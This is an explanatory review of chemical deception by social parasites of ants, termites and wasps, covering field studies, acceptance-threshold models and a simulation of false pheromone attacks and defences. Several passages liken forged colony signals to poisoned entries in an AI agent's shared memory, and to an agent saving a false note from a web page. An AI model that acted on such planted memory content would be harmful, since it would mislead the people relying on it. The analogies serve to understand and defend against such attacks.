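Hosts might tolerate a badly matched guest because they do not notice its odour. Inui, Shimizu-kaya and colleagues (2015), in *Various Chemical Strategies to Deceive Ants in Three Arhopala Species*, tested this by separating the odour from the animal. They studied butterfly caterpillars in Borneo that eat the leaves of *Macaranga* trees. Ants live in the hollow stems of these trees and normally drive leaf-eaters away. Each caterpillar species lives on its own species of tree, with its own species of ant.

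*Arhopala amphimuta* caterpillars do not smell like their host ants. Only 10 per cent of their hydrocarbons are compounds they share with the ants, and 71 per cent are very long molecules that the ants lack. Researchers washed the odour off caterpillars, coated small Teflon rods with it and offered the rods to ants. The caterpillars' usual hosts attacked these rods more than rods treated with solvent alone. But when the researchers put live caterpillars on leaves and watched for ten minutes, the usual hosts mostly tended them, while ants from two other tree species often attacked them.

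The host ants can therefore detect that the odour is foreign, but something about the living caterpillar stops them from acting on it. Nectar is the obvious candidate, since the caterpillar secretes small drops of it from a gland on its back. Inui and colleagues did not test the nectar and regard this explanation as unproven.

Two related caterpillars gave different results. *A. dajagaka* shares 21 compounds with its host ants, and these make up 81 per cent of its hydrocarbons. Its hosts inspected the coated rods but did not attack them much, while ants from other trees attacked them often. Ants on all three trees nevertheless received live *A. dajagaka* fairly well. When ants attacked one, it pushed out a pair of small tentacles, and within minutes the attackers were tending it. This species also produces larger drops of nectar than *A. amphimuta*.

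*A. zylda* has almost no hydrocarbons. Its hosts attacked the coated rods in 7 per cent of contacts, close to the 5 per cent for plain solvent, which fits the idea of chemical insignificance. But the ants of the other two trees attacked in 22.5 and 13.3 per cent of contacts. They may have been reacting to other compounds on the caterpillar's surface, probably triterpenoids, which an analysis of hydrocarbons alone would miss.

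A ten-minute trial also misses slow rejection. In earlier trials, every *A. amphimuta* caterpillar that the researchers moved to the wrong tree vanished before it finished growing. Five of eight *A. zylda* seemed to settle safely on the wrong trees, then vanished too. The researchers suspect that the ants eventually removed them.

### An armed parasite that the hosts recognise

The guest ant *Megalomyrmex symmetochus* barely mimics its host's odour. It lives for years in the nests of *Sericomyrmex amabilis*, a fungus-farming ant in Panama, and eats both the fungus and the brood. The two species share only one hydrocarbon, and their odours have a dissimilarity of about 0.97 on a scale where 1 means no overlap. The parasite has less hydrocarbon than its host, but also carries large amounts of a volatile venom. The biologist Rachelle Adams and her collaborators concluded that neither mimicry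 nor a faint odour fully accounts for the hosts' behaviour, according to Ohio State University's *Why freeloader baby-eating ants are welcomed to the colony* (2018).

The experiments compared hosts with and without experience of the parasite. In each trial, five host workers shared a small dish with a piece of fungus and one introduced ant. Workers from parasite-free colonies bit the parasites about as readily as they bit foreign ants of their own species. Workers from parasitised colonies treated their own parasites much like nestmates, but more often made a mild threat, opening their jaws, when the parasite came from another nest. These hosts could evidently tell their own parasites from those of other nests, and had presumably learned to accept the ones they lived with.

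The parasite's venom makes attacking it dangerous. In *Guest-ant social parasites avoid conflict with social hosts using venom signaling*, Boot, Sozanski and colleagues (2026) analysed 51 videos, each showing one parasite meeting five workers from a parasite-free colony. The hosts, which cannot sting but can bite off legs and antennae, nearly always started the fighting. The parasites stung 25 times, and 92 times they raised or waved their abdomens, which can release venom into the air. In every encounter with both a bite and a sting, the bite came first.

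Before a bite, the parasites mostly raised the abdomen, and afterwards they were more likely to wave it or sting. Hosts showed submission more often, by backing away, turning or tucking in their antennae, in encounters where the parasite had raised its abdomen. Boot and colleagues interpret the display as an honest warning. Waving the abdomen had no clear effect on the hosts, perhaps because parasites do it when the hosts are already committed to attack. The researchers observed the displays without controlling them, so the link with submission is a correlation.

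The parasite can back up its warning by stinging, but its venom is limited. The team estimated from the size of the venom sac that it holds about nine drops. It would take at least three drops to kill a host with 90 per cent probability, so one parasite could kill about three hosts. Hosts outnumber parasites in the nest by at least two to one, so the parasites have a reason to avoid fights too.

The parasites also protect the colony by stinging *Gnamptogenys hartmani*, a raiding ant that otherwise devastates the fungus gardens. National Geographic's *Mercenary ants protect farmers with chemical weapons* describes a comparison between the parasites and the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which can cause chronic illness in people with two copies but protects people with one copy against malaria. Whether the parasite does more good than harm depends on how common the raiders are. The hosts may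 be better off tolerating the parasite even if they recognise it.

### When should a worker accept a stranger?

A worker can mistakenly accept an intruder or reject a nestmate, and being stricter makes the first mistake rarer but the second more common. In *The Evolution of Conspecific Acceptance Thresholds* (1989), the biologist Hudson Kern Reeve analysed how much dissimilarity an animal should tolerate given this trade-off. The basic rule depends on how much harm each mistake does compared with the other.

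Let d be the dissimilarity between an animal's odour and the worker's template. The other quantities are:

- f_N(d) and f_I(d): how common dissimilarity d is among nestmates and among intruders
- p_N and p_I: the proportions of encounters that are with nestmates and with intruders
- C_A: the cost to the colony of accepting an intruder
- C_R: the cost to the colony of rejecting a nestmate

Correct decisions cost nothing in this simple version. Suppose the worker accepts everyone at dissimilarity d. The intruders among them make up a share p_I f_I(d) of its encounters, so its mistakes cost p_I f_I(d) C_A on average. If it instead rejects everyone at that dissimilarity, its mistakes cost p_N f_N(d) C_R. Accepting is cheaper when

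p_I f_I(d) C_A < p_N f_N(d) C_R

Dividing both sides by p_N C_R f_I(d) gives the rule: accept when

f_N(d)/f_I(d) > p_I C_A/(p_N C_R)

The left side measures how much more typical the odour is of a nestmate than of an intruder. The right side sets how strong that evidence must be. If the left side falls steadily as d rises, the rule reduces to a single cut-off, and the worker should accept any odour with d below it.

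If one encounter in 1,000 is with an intruder, and wrongly accepting an intruder does 100 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting a nestmate, the right side is (0.001 × 100)/(0.999 × 1), or about 0.1. The worker should then reject an odour only if it is at least ten times as common among intruders as among nestmates.

If 40 per cent of intruders but only 2 per cent of nestmates have a certain level of dissimilarity, the ratio is 0.05 and the worker should reject. Over 1,000 encounters, it would turn away about 20 nestmates, a loss of 20, but avoid an expected loss of 40 from intruders. If 10 per cent of nestmates are that dissimilar, the ratio is 0.25 and the worker should accept, because rejection would mean a loss of about 100 to avoid the same expected loss of 40. Because intruders are rare, even a mediocre copy can get past a worker following the best available rule.

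A perfect copy has the same distribution of dissimilarities as the nestmates, so f_N(d) equals f_I(d) and their ratio is 1 at every value of d. Because the ratio is constant, the rule can only accept everyone or reject everyone. Since 1 is greater than 0.1, the worker should always let the copy in. Moving the cut-off doesn't help, because it would exclude the same proportion of nestmates as of intruders.

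In this example, the rule would switch to rejecting everyone once intruders made up more than one encounter in 101. A colony could hardly follow it, because workers would have to turn away all their nestmates. Each wrong rejection would also do much more harm as the colony fell apart, which would push the rule back towards acceptance.

"Perfect" here refers only to the odour that d measures. An intruder that smells exactly right may still be the wrong size or move in the wrong way. A worker that notices this can apply the same rule to odour, size and movement together.

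The rule needs one change to cover *Megalomyrmex*, because rejecting an armed parasite is itself expensive. If K is the cost of correctly rejecting an intruder, accepting one costs the colony only C_A − K more than rejecting it, and the right side becomes

p_I (C_A − K)/(p_N C_R)

When fighting the parasite does more harm than living with it, this value is negative and the worker should accept the parasite however strange it smells. Protection against raiders has the same effect because it lowers C_A. The hosts' behaviour fits this rule, and Ohio State University estimates that about three quarters of their colonies contain parasites. But this does not test the rule, because Boot and colleagues did not measure how submitting affects the number of offspring a host colony produces.

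The *Macaranga* caterpillars may benefit from being rare. Most ant colonies on their host trees have none, so p_I is low and the ants have little to gain by being strict.

### How hosts fight back

Hosts can become stricter when parasites are common. Cape honeybee workers invade the colonies of another honeybee subspecies and try to reproduce there. Neumann and Pirk (2019), in *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*, found that colonies defended themselves more strongly against a second invasion. Under the rule, an earlier invasion is evidence that p_I is higher than it seemed. The bees rejected most invaders before the invaders had made much of the queen-like secretion that would have given them away, so the bees probably relied on other cues, perhaps hydrocarbons.

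A host population can also become harder to copy. In *Is parasite pressure a driver of chemical cue diversity in ants?* (2011), Martin, Helanterä and Drijfhout compared Finnish populations of the ant *Formica fusca*, which parasitic ants exploit heavily, with British ones, which live without those parasites. The Finnish ants were good at recognising foreign eggs and ants. The British ants had lost this ability and also had fewer varieties of the hydrocarbons that seem to matter most for recognition. The two groups had similar genetic diversity, so chance loss in a small population is an unlikely explanation. But the comparison is essentially between two countries, which may differ in other ways. In *Ant recognition cue diversity is higher in the presence of slavemaking ants* (2016), Jongepier and Foitzik found a similar pattern in the hosts of slave-making ants.

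Varied odours should protect hosts better against a parasite that makes its own fixed blend than against one that rubs the odour off its current hosts. Against the second kind, von Beeren and colleagues expect evolution to favour hosts that keep the parasite from picking up their odour. For instance, a colony that kept the silverfish away from newly emerged workers would deprive it of much of its disguise.

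A colony also has many workers to check each visitor. Esponda and Gordon (2015), in *Distributed nestmate recognition in ants*, proposed that each ant has its own boundary between acceptable and foreign odours, shaped by the ants it has met. No worker needs to know the colony's full range of odours. One worker may reject an intruder that another accepts, and the colony can respond even if only some workers react.

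To estimate how much this could help, suppose each worker reacts to one intruder in 10 and one nestmate in 1,000, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one of n workers reacts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the chance for a single worker. After meeting 20 workers, an intruder has an 88 per cent chance of provoking a reaction, and a nestmate has a 2 per cent chance. The real advantage is probably smaller, because nestmates learn from much the same odours and so tend to make the same mistakes. If an intruder copies the colony's odour perfectly, the advantage disappears, because each worker reacts to it as often as to a nestmate and the chance after 20 encounters is 2 per cent for both.

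Hosts may still resist after a parasite has defeated their recognition system. *Do host species evolve a specific response to slave-making ants?* describes how slave-making ants obtain their workers. Scouts search for a host nest, then return with nestmates and carry off the brood. When the stolen young emerge in the parasites' nest, they learn the odour of the mixed colony and raise the parasites' brood. The template they use to recognise nestmates now includes the parasites' odour, so they cannot identify the parasites as enemies by comparing odours with it.

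In *First evidence for slave rebellion* (2009), Achenbach and Foitzik reported that enslaved *Temnothorax* workers killed about two thirds of the female pupae of their captors, the slave-making ant *Protomognathus americanus*. Killing the pupae doesn't free the workers or let them reproduce, but it may protect relatives in nearby colonies, because a slave-maker nest that raises fewer workers and queens is less of a threat.

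## Do parasites also forge signals in the colony's shared surroundings?

The parasites described so far carry the forged odour on their own bodies, so a worker that smells it also encounters the parasite. A poisoned memory entry sits in a shared store, where an agent can read it without ever encountering whoever wrote it. The closest insect cases are those where an outsider puts a misleading chemical mark on something the whole colony responds to, such as its egg pile, its nest, its queen or the ground outside.

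### How termites recognise an egg

Termite workers gather their queens' eggs, pile them in nursery chambers and lick them often. Their saliva keeps the eggs from drying out and protects them from infection. In nests of the genus *Reticulitermes*, the piles often also contain small brown balls, which biologists call termite balls. These are sclerotia, the hard resting bodies of a fungus. MykoWeb's *Termite Balls and Cuckoo Eggs* reports from a few to more than 800 per nest.

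The workers are blind, so they judge an egg by touch and by its chemistry. A worker always grips the oval egg by its short side, so a ball of the same width feels right even though the egg is about twice as long. According to MykoWeb, workers reject dummy eggs that are too big or too small. The balls are also as smooth as real eggs, and much smoother than the sclerotia of related fungi.

Matsuura, Tamura and colleagues (2007), in *The Antibacterial Protein Lysozyme Identified as the Termite Egg Recognition Pheromone*, used glass beads to find the chemical part of the check termites use to recognise eggs. The beads were half a millimetre across, the width of an egg. The team put ten workers in a small dish with ten real eggs and 20 beads coated with a test substance, and counted the beads in the egg pile after 24 and 48 hours.

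Fats and waxes extracted from eggs had no effect. A watery extract worked well until the team treated it with a protein-digesting enzyme, so the signal had to be a protein. They purified it and concluded from its size and its effect on bacteria that it was lysozyme, a common antibacterial enzyme. Commercial lysozyme from hens' eggs also got beads into the pile, which is stronger evidence than size alone, even though it shares only about 40 per cent of its amino-acid sequence with the termite version. Four other proteins had no effect on their own.

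The team also left 31,500 dummy eggs in the foraging area of a mature wild termite colony. Within 48 hours the workers had carried 6,098 of them, about 19 per cent, into the egg piles. The workers may have rejected the rest or never found them. For pest control, Matsuura and colleagues propose filling dummy eggs with pesticide and letting the workers carry them to the centre of the nest.

Lysozyme is only a loose marker of an egg. Termites accept eggs from other colonies and, within this genus, from other species. Workers' saliva also contains lysozyme, and because they use saliva for building and for burying corpses, the enzyme is all over the nest. Matsuura and colleagues suggest that this is why workers also check an egg's shape. The lysozyme in saliva may also help the fungus, since a worker that licks a fungal ball presumably leaves some on it.

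### How the fungus imitates an egg

The fungus also produces part of the egg signal. *Cuckoo Fungus Mimics Termite Eggs by Producing the Cellulose-Digesting Enzyme β-Glucosidase* reports that the signal has two components, lysozyme and β-glucosidase, an enzyme that helps break down the cellulose in wood. Termites produce both components in their saliva and eggs. The fungus produces β-glucosidase, and workers tended the balls only when it did. Both the fungus and the termites digest cellulose, so the fungus may have had the enzyme before it began to mimic termite eggs.

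A second fungus has also evolved to mimic termite eggs. Matsuura and Yashiro (2010) found that the balls in nests of another termite, *Nasutitermes takasagoensis*, belong to a fungus only distantly related to the first. The two kinds of termite prefer eggs of different sizes, and each fungus makes balls of a size that matches its host's preference. This is good evidence that the workers' egg preferences shaped the evolution of the balls, whether or not the termites benefit from them.

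The fungal balls are forged eggs that sit in the colony's egg pile and mislead the workers who tend it. The fungus cannot get into the nursery by itself. Workers carry the balls in, much as an AI agent may itself save a false note that it found on a web page.

### Do the termites mistake the balls for eggs?

Two studies dispute that the workers are deceived. In *The nest fungus of the lower termite Reticulitermes labralis* (2019), Ye, Li and colleagues placed 30 termite balls on each of 15 laboratory nests, five nests for each of three Chinese species. The colonies had lived without termite balls for a year. After 24 hours, two of the species had taken every ball inside, while the third, *R. aculabialis*, had left all 30 on every nest. The researchers then gave *R. labralis* workers a single egg among ten balls and repeated the test five times. The workers picked up the egg first, and Ye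 and colleagues concluded that they do not confuse eggs with balls.

Costa-Leonardo, Janei and da Silva (2024), in *New reports on the association between eggs and sclerotium-forming fungi*, reached the same conclusion about termites in the American tropics. They found fungal balls in the nests of four species. The workers preferred the balls associated with their own species and did not mistake them for eggs.

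These results show that workers can tell a ball from an egg, but not why they put balls in the egg pile. A worker that prefers real eggs may still accept a ball as a poorer example of one. The acceptance rule in the previous section works the same way, since it accepts anything below the cut-off, no matter how much better another candidate is.

Ye and colleagues suggest that workers choose the balls because the fungus is useful, and that they recognise useful fungi by their β-glucosidase. Workers tend balls only when the fungus makes this enzyme, but that finding fits usefulness and deception equally well. The glass beads are harder to explain by usefulness, because workers carry beads coated with hen lysozyme to the egg pile even though the beads are no use to them as food or as partners. The egg signal on an object of the right size is evidently enough, so a fungus could exploit it without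 offering anything. Some deception is therefore likely in *Reticulitermes speratus*, the Japanese species in the bead experiments, but the other termites may differ.

### Does the fungus harm the termites?

Matsuura has changed his mind about whether the termites benefit from the fungus. Matsuura (2005), in *Distribution of termite egg-mimicking fungi (“termite balls”) in Reticulitermes spp*, called the relationship mutualistic and reported that the balls improved egg survival, probably because the fungus produces antibiotics. A year later, Scientific American's *When a Fungus Has a Ball* reported his finding that the balls neither helped nor harmed eggs that workers were tending in petri dishes. He concluded that only the fungus benefited.

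The fungus can kill eggs. When Ye and colleagues left egg piles without workers, the balls sprouted and their threads invaded the eggs. None sprouted when workers were present. The danger to a healthy colony therefore seems small, although it could grow if the colony lost many of its workers.

A less visible burden is the labour. In Scientific American's *By Looking Carefully, Japanese Scientist Discovers the Secrets of Termite Balls*, the biologist Rob Dunn points out that some nests contain more balls than eggs, and that tending so many extra "eggs" must put some strain on the workers. He also thinks the antibiotics may help the young termites. He considers any such benefit incidental, but thinks it might explain why the termites never evolved stronger defences.

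The evidence for a benefit is no better. Costa-Leonardo and colleagues call the relationship an optional mutualism in which the termites probably gain digestive enzymes. Ye and colleagues showed that the fungus can digest cellulose completely in a flask, and suggest that the termites may also eat its threads. But neither group showed that colonies with fungal balls grow faster or raise more young.

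It is uncertain whether even the fungus benefits. The nest shelters it from competitors, but according to MykoWeb the balls can sprout only after workers have thrown them onto the colony's rubbish heap. Calling the fungus a social parasite, which implies that it harms the colony, therefore goes beyond the evidence. The dummy eggs are still strong evidence that a false item can enter the store and receive the same care as the real ones.

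### Wasps that change the odour of the nest

Some parasites alter the template against which their hosts judge odours. The best example comes from paper wasps, which, like ants and termites, recognise nestmates by their hydrocarbons. A female that founds a nest builds a paper comb from chewed plant fibres and strokes her abdomen over it, leaving her odour on the surface. Young wasps learn their template from this paper in the first hours after they emerge, and they learn to recognise nestmates only if the nest still has its hydrocarbons.

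Elia, Blancato and colleagues (2017), in *Nest signature changes throughout colony cycle and after social parasite invasion*, followed the wasp *Polistes biglumis* in the western Alps for a summer. Its parasite, the wasp *P. atrimandibularis*, invades with about a fifth of its host's hydrocarbons. It enters the nest peacefully, eats the youngest brood and lays its own eggs, which the host female rears. The researchers visited the nests weekly and cut a piece of nest paper about a centimetre square from the outer wall. They analysed 193 pieces from 15 nests without parasites and 40 with them.

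The parasitised nests carried alkenes that never appeared on the other nests and were already known from the odour of parasites before they invade. The parasites had chosen their nests, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the alkenes almost certainly came from the parasites. Parasitic paper wasps often rub their abdomens over a host's nest, and a related species, *P. sulcifer*, left its own compounds even on artificial nests made of plastic and aluminium. On the parasitised nests in the Alps, the total amount of hydrocarbon also did not build up over the summer as usual.

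At this stage the parasite leaves its own odour, not a copy of the host's, in the place where young wasps learn what their colony smells like. To see how this could help, suppose a host colony's odour contains four compounds at 50, 30, 20 and 0 per cent, and a parasite carries them at 40, 20, 20 and 20 per cent. The dissimilarity between them is 0.20. If the nest paper held equal parts of both blends, a young wasp would learn a template of 45, 25, 20 and 10 per cent. The parasite would then differ from the template by only 0.10, half the original distance, without having changed its own odour. The host female that built the nest would also differ from the template by 0.10.

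Elia and colleagues measured the odour of the nest paper but did not test what the young wasps had learned from it. The parasite invaded early enough to influence them, between 10 June and 10 July, and the hosts' brood began to emerge in mid-July. But the parasite's own odour also changes. Within about a month of invading, it has lost its most distinctive alkenes and taken on its host's longer hydrocarbons, and the hosts treat it as a nestmate. Marking the nest may contribute to this acceptance, or the new body odour may be enough.

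Experiments on other insects make it plausible that the nest affects how wasps recognize nestmates. Elia and colleagues cite one in which researchers swapped the soil between colonies of the ant *Camponotus aethiops*. The ants came to smell more like the colony that had supplied their new soil, and that colony's workers attacked them less. When researchers swapped wax combs between honeybee colonies, the bees became more tolerant of outsiders, which suggests that their template had changed. A parasite that alters the nest could therefore mislead every wasp that learns the colony's odor from it, including wasps that have not yet met the parasite.

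### Queens that turn workers against their mother

In some parasitic ant species, a young queen takes over an existing colony instead of founding her own, so she has to get rid of the resident queen. Many of these parasites kill her themselves. AntWiki's *The Ants Chapter 12*, an online copy of part of the textbook by Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson, describes *Bothriomyrmex* queens in North Africa that settle on the host queen's back and slowly cut off her head. *Lasius reginae* queens throttle their rivals. In another North African species, *Monomorium salomonis*, the workers kill their own queen and adopt the parasite. Biologists have known this since 1906, but they don't know what makes the workers do it.

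Shimada, Tanaka and Takasuka described a possible method in November 2025. According to Science News' *This parasitic ant tricks workers into committing matricide*, they watched invading queens of two *Lasius* species in small laboratory colonies. Each invader first spent time among the workers and picked up their odour. She then approached the workers' mother, the resident queen, and sprayed her with abdominal fluid. The workers then attacked the resident queen.

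One *L. umbratus* queen sprayed an *L. japonicus* queen twice, and the *L. japonicus* workers killed their own queen within half a day. An *L. orientalis* queen sprayed an *L. flavus* queen 16 times in 20 hours. The *L. flavus* workers kept attacking their queen until she died four days later, and then dismembered her. These are single takeovers, so they give little idea of how long a takeover usually lasts or how often it fails.

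The researchers think the spray is probably formic acid, an irritant that some ants use in defence, but they have not yet tested whether synthetic formic acid has the same effect. Such a test would also show whether the workers respond to the fluid alone or only when the invader is present. The fluid might mark the queen as a threat, or it might cover the odour her workers recognise her by. The second possibility is plausible because harvester ants attacked their own nestmates after ozone had damaged only part of the nestmates' odour.

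The parasitic *Lasius* queen puts a misleading mark on the colony's own queen, which gets the workers to kill their mother. The fungus, by contrast, gets workers to accept a false item. The parasite also relies on ordinary mimicry to get close enough to the host queen. Killing the host queen does not guarantee the parasite's success. Christine Johnson, an ant biologist at the American Museum of Natural History who was not involved in the study, told Science News that workers may accept the new queen but not adopt her young.

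### False alarms in slave raids

Slave-making ants need to confuse another colony only briefly, while they carry off its brood. AntWiki describes the raids of the European species *Formica sanguinea*, in which the first raiders to arrive surround the nest and wait for the others. The defenders either prepare to fight or pick up their young and try to break out, and the raiders snatch the young from them.

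An American relative, *Formica subintegra*, also sprays the colonies it raids. Regnier and Wilson reported in 1971 that each worker has a hugely enlarged gland in its abdomen, which holds about 700 micrograms of the spray, a mixture of three related compounds called acetates. They called the acetates "propaganda substances" because they alarm and scatter the defenders. The acetates evaporate slowly, so the effect lasts.

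The forged signal is an alarm in the air over the battlefield rather than on any one ant's body, and it misleads the defenders as a group. As an action mark, it only has to make them leave their brood unguarded.

How far this is deception depends on why the defenders scatter. They may respond to the acetates as they would to their own alarm signal, as the word "propaganda" suggests. But the spray could also clear the nest by hurting or repelling them, which would make it a weapon like the venom of *Megalomyrmex*. AntWiki says only that the acetates work "at least in part" as propaganda, so both explanations may apply.

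### Following trails and forging them

Many animals exploit ant trails, but most only follow them. Beetles, millipedes, wasps and other guests of army ants follow the ants' odour trails when the colony moves, according to AntWiki. Some ant species share a nest and its trails but keep their brood apart. Others rob ants along their trails. In India, observers saw *Crematogaster* ants wait beside the path of a grain-collecting species and threaten the returning workers until they gave up their loads.

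None of these animals puts false information into the trail. The marks still lead where the ants that laid them went, and any harm comes from outsiders reading them. In a shared memory, the equivalent would be an outsider reading the agents' notes, which is a breach of privacy rather than memory poisoning.

Ants can be led by a trail that no ant laid. Regnier and Wilson painted trails on the ground with an extract from the whole bodies of *Formica rubicunda* workers, another slave-making species. When they drew a trail away from the nest in the afternoon, when this species usually raids, the workers rushed out along it as if on a real raid. At the end of the trail, the experimenters presented them with part of a colony of a species that *F. rubicunda* enslaves. The ants fought its workers and carried its pupae home.

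Scouts probably start natural raids the same way, by laying a trail home from a nest they have found. In the experiment, the raiders set off without any sign that a living scout had found a target. But the trail led to real pupae, so the experiment does not show how long the ants would have kept following a trail that led to nothing. It also does not identify the compound they followed, because the extract came from whole ants.

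There does not seem to be a well-documented case of a parasite or predator laying a false trail of this kind in nature. One possible reason is that trails fade, and workers that find nothing at the end have little reason to renew them. The forger would have to keep renewing the trail itself, whereas the termite fungus has workers to tend its forgery. Another possible reason is that a parasite that lives on a colony's food would gain little from misdirecting its foragers. Both explanations are speculative. Most of the direct evidence on how a persistent false trail would affect a colony comes from computer simulations.

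## What does false pheromone do to a simulated colony?

*Hacking the Colony* (Aswale, López and colleagues, 2022) simulates an ant colony in which some members lay food pheromone that leads nowhere. It cites social parasites, including guests that share a colony's odour and slave-makers that spray a false alarm, as evidence that outsiders can exploit a colony's chemical signals. The simulation assumes that honest ants cannot tell false pheromone from real pheromone, or attackers from nestmates. It can therefore show how much damage false pheromone could do if it went undetected, but not whether real ants would detect it.

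### How the simulated ants find food

The colony has 1,024 ants, and each run lasts 50,000 steps. The nest is in the middle of a flat rectangle, with a single food source near the edge. The program divides the ground into small squares and stores the strength of two pheromones in each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. An ant looking for food lays home pheromone, which other ants can follow back to the nest. An ant carrying food lays food pheromone, which they can follow to the source. The strength of each deposit is

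1000 exp(−λτ)

where λ is 0.01 and τ is the number of steps since the ant left the nest or, if it is carrying food, since it found the food. A deposit has a strength of 1,000 when τ is 0, 368 when τ is 100 and 135 when τ is 200. A food trail is therefore strongest near the food.

Every seven steps, an ant samples 32 random points around it and turns towards the one with the most pheromone, with some random error. If it detects none, it keeps walking straight. It doesn't remember where it found food.

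Both pheromones lose one unit of strength per simulated second. A step lasts 0.016 seconds and a run lasts 800 seconds, so a full-strength deposit from the first step would still have 200 units left at the end. When an ant marks a square that already has pheromone, the program keeps the stronger of the two values instead of adding them. Deposits from twenty honest ants on the same path therefore can't add up to outweigh one fresh false deposit, which helps a small group of attackers.

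### How a few attackers starve the colony

The attackers start in the nest, facing the food. After 100 steps they start laying food pheromone continuously, with τ counted from that moment. In an early version of the attack, their deposits weakened as τ rose, and the trap failed after about 10,000 steps. Aswale and colleagues then reset an attacker's τ to 0 whenever it happened to cross the nest. The attackers follow the false trails too, so they gather around the nest and surround it with strong pheromone. Honest ants that set out for food end up circling near the nest.

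Without attackers, an honest ant collects 21.74 pieces of food on average. When 32 attackers make up 3.13 per cent of the colony and their false pheromone evaporates at the ordinary rate, the average falls to 0.14. Only 13.1 per cent of the honest ants deliver any food, and they do so in roughly the first fifth of the run. Most of these ants get trapped when they set out again. Ants that find food still get home, because they follow the home pheromone, which the attackers do not forge.

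The team also varied how fast the false pheromone evaporated. When it never evaporated, four attackers (0.39 per cent of the colony) cut the food collected per honest ant to about 5 per cent of normal. When it evaporated more than about five times faster than ordinary pheromone, attackers had to make up a large share of the colony to do much harm. At exactly five times the ordinary rate, a full-strength false mark lasts 200 seconds, a quarter of the run. At that rate, 128 attackers (12.5 per cent of the colony) still reduced the average to about 0.12 pieces of food per honest ant, although honest ants continued to find food slowly.

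Attackers can thus make up for small numbers by leaving pheromone that lasts longer. An entry in an AI agent's memory is most like the pheromone that never evaporates. But these results do not show that a colony would be safer if all its pheromone evaporated faster, because Aswale and colleagues sped up the evaporation of only the false pheromone. If attackers used the colony's own pheromone, false and genuine trails would evaporate at the same rate, and speeding up evaporation would weaken both.

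### Warning other ants about a trail

As a defence, the team gave honest ants a third substance, cautionary pheromone. Where it is stronger than the food pheromone on a square, ants ignore the food pheromone there. Each ant has a store of patience, ρ, which runs down while it follows a food trail without finding food. While searching, it lays cautionary pheromone with a strength of

1000 exp(−λρ)

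If the maximum patience is 250, an ant that has just set out lays a warning of 82 units, and an ant with no patience left lays one of 1,000. An ant that finds food regains all its patience. Patience also recovers gradually where there is no food pheromone, since there is nothing to warn about.

This defence tests a trail by whether it leads to food. The false pheromone smells exactly like the real kind, but an ant that follows it for long enough without finding food has some evidence that the trail is false. So the false trails are not strictly indistinguishable from genuine ones.

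With the best settings, the defence recovered much of the lost food in two of the three attacks that the team examined:

| Attackers' share of colony | Evaporation of false pheromone | Food per honest ant, no defence | Food per honest ant, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.13% | Ordinary rate | 0.14 | More than 8 |
| 12.5% | Five times faster | About 0.12 | Almost 8 |
| 50% | None | 0.02 | 0.35 |

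In the first case, the harvest rose almost sixtyfold, but was still less than half of the 21.74 pieces ants collect without attackers. One reason is that ants waste time on a false trail before their warnings become strong enough to overrule it. The warnings also don't stop the attackers from laying more pheromone. When honest ants' patience was very low or recovered slowly, they doubted good trails too and collected between one and five pieces each.

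The defence failed completely against the 50 per cent attack, in which the false pheromone never evaporated but the warnings did. Aswale and colleagues found the honest ants stuck in a ring around the nest, where their warnings faded too quickly to help. The cap of 1,000 on any deposit also explains the failure, because a warning must be stronger than a false mark to overrule it and can at best equal one at full strength. If the false pheromone evaporates, it drops below 1,000 and a fresh warning can overrule it.

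The attackers in these tests never laid cautionary pheromone. If they could, they might use this defence to attack the colony by marking genuine trails as false.

It is also unclear whether real ants use anything similar. Hunt and colleagues describe Pharaoh's ants using a repellent "no entry" pheromone to mark trail branches that lead to no food, but *Combining social and private information* (Freas, Buehlmann and Spetch, 2026) reports that later attempts to reproduce the effect failed.

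### Would real ants stay trapped?

The simulated ants cannot learn. Aswale and colleagues support this by citing an experiment on black garden ants, but that experiment found a narrower limit on learning. In *Hard limits to cognitive flexibility* (Wenig, Bach and Czaczkes, 2021), ants entered a Y-shaped maze where an arm with a pheromone trail led to bitter quinine and an unmarked arm led to sugar. At first, they chose the sugar arm only about 6.5 per cent of the time. After about ten trials they chose it half the time, but they did no better after 25, even when the researchers added an electric shock to the punishment. When lemon scent replaced the trail in a similar test, all 12 ants avoided the scent after a single punishment.

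Garden ants can therefore learn to ignore a trail pheromone, though apparently not to treat it as a warning. Ignoring it would be enough to free an ant from the ring around the simulated nest, and the cautionary pheromone works in the same way. But an ant that ignored all food pheromone would also get no help from trails that do lead to food.

Real ants also remember routes. Freas and colleagues describe a field test in which researchers moved pheromone-marked paper to the wrong branch of a maze used by the giant tropical ant *Paraponera clavata*. Most inexperienced ants followed the pheromone, but most experienced ones went to the branch where they had found food before. In the simulation, an ant that has just brought food home is as easy to mislead as one that has never left the nest. The model therefore probably overestimates the harm to experienced foragers, though it may be about right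 for new ones.

The effect was smaller in field tests on real ants, though these tested a different kind of interference. Westermann, Suckling and Lester (2014), in *Disruption of Foraging by a Dominant Invasive Species*, put out cards with 50 pieces of marzipan where Argentine ants competed with other species in New Zealand. They added drops of a synthetic compound that disrupts the Argentine ants' trail-following to some of the cards. At the highest dose, one rival species took about 28 pieces, up from 5, another took 20, up from 4, and a third took 7, up from 2. The Argentine ants still took roughly 22 to 43 of the 50 pieces, depending on the rival.

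The compound swamped the ants' sense of smell without leading them anywhere in particular, so its effect was closer to jamming than to forgery. It may not even be the ants' own signal. *Alternative Methods of Ant (Hymenoptera: Formicidae) Control* reports that researchers long thought it was part of the Argentine ant's trail pheromone but later could not detect it in the trails.

Artificial agents can be more flexible than the simulated ants. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Aina and Ha (2025) had up to eight simulated robots learn by trial and error how to respond to virtual pheromone. But the robots were learning to cooperate on a digging task, so the results do not show whether such robots would learn to discount forged marks.

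### Forged ants in a computer network

Computer scientists had studied false trails twenty years before *Hacking the Colony*. In *When Ants Attack*, Zhong and Evans (2002) examined AntNet, a method of routing data that imitates foraging ants. They took the ants' trail system as their precedent and did not discuss social parasites.

In AntNet, computers send out small exploratory packets, called ants, to find routes to a destination. Each packet returns along the same route, and the computers on the way raise their rating of that route according to how fast it was. These ratings serve as pheromone. The computers accept every returning packet as accurate, so a single compromised computer can distort the others' ratings.

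Zhong and Evans simulated a network of five computers with a fast route, which took 3.2 milliseconds, and a slow one, which took 4.8. A compromised computer on the slow route forged ten returning packets for every real one. The forged packets carried the correct time for the slow route but had never made the trip. The quantity of forged packets alone made the slow route the preferred one.

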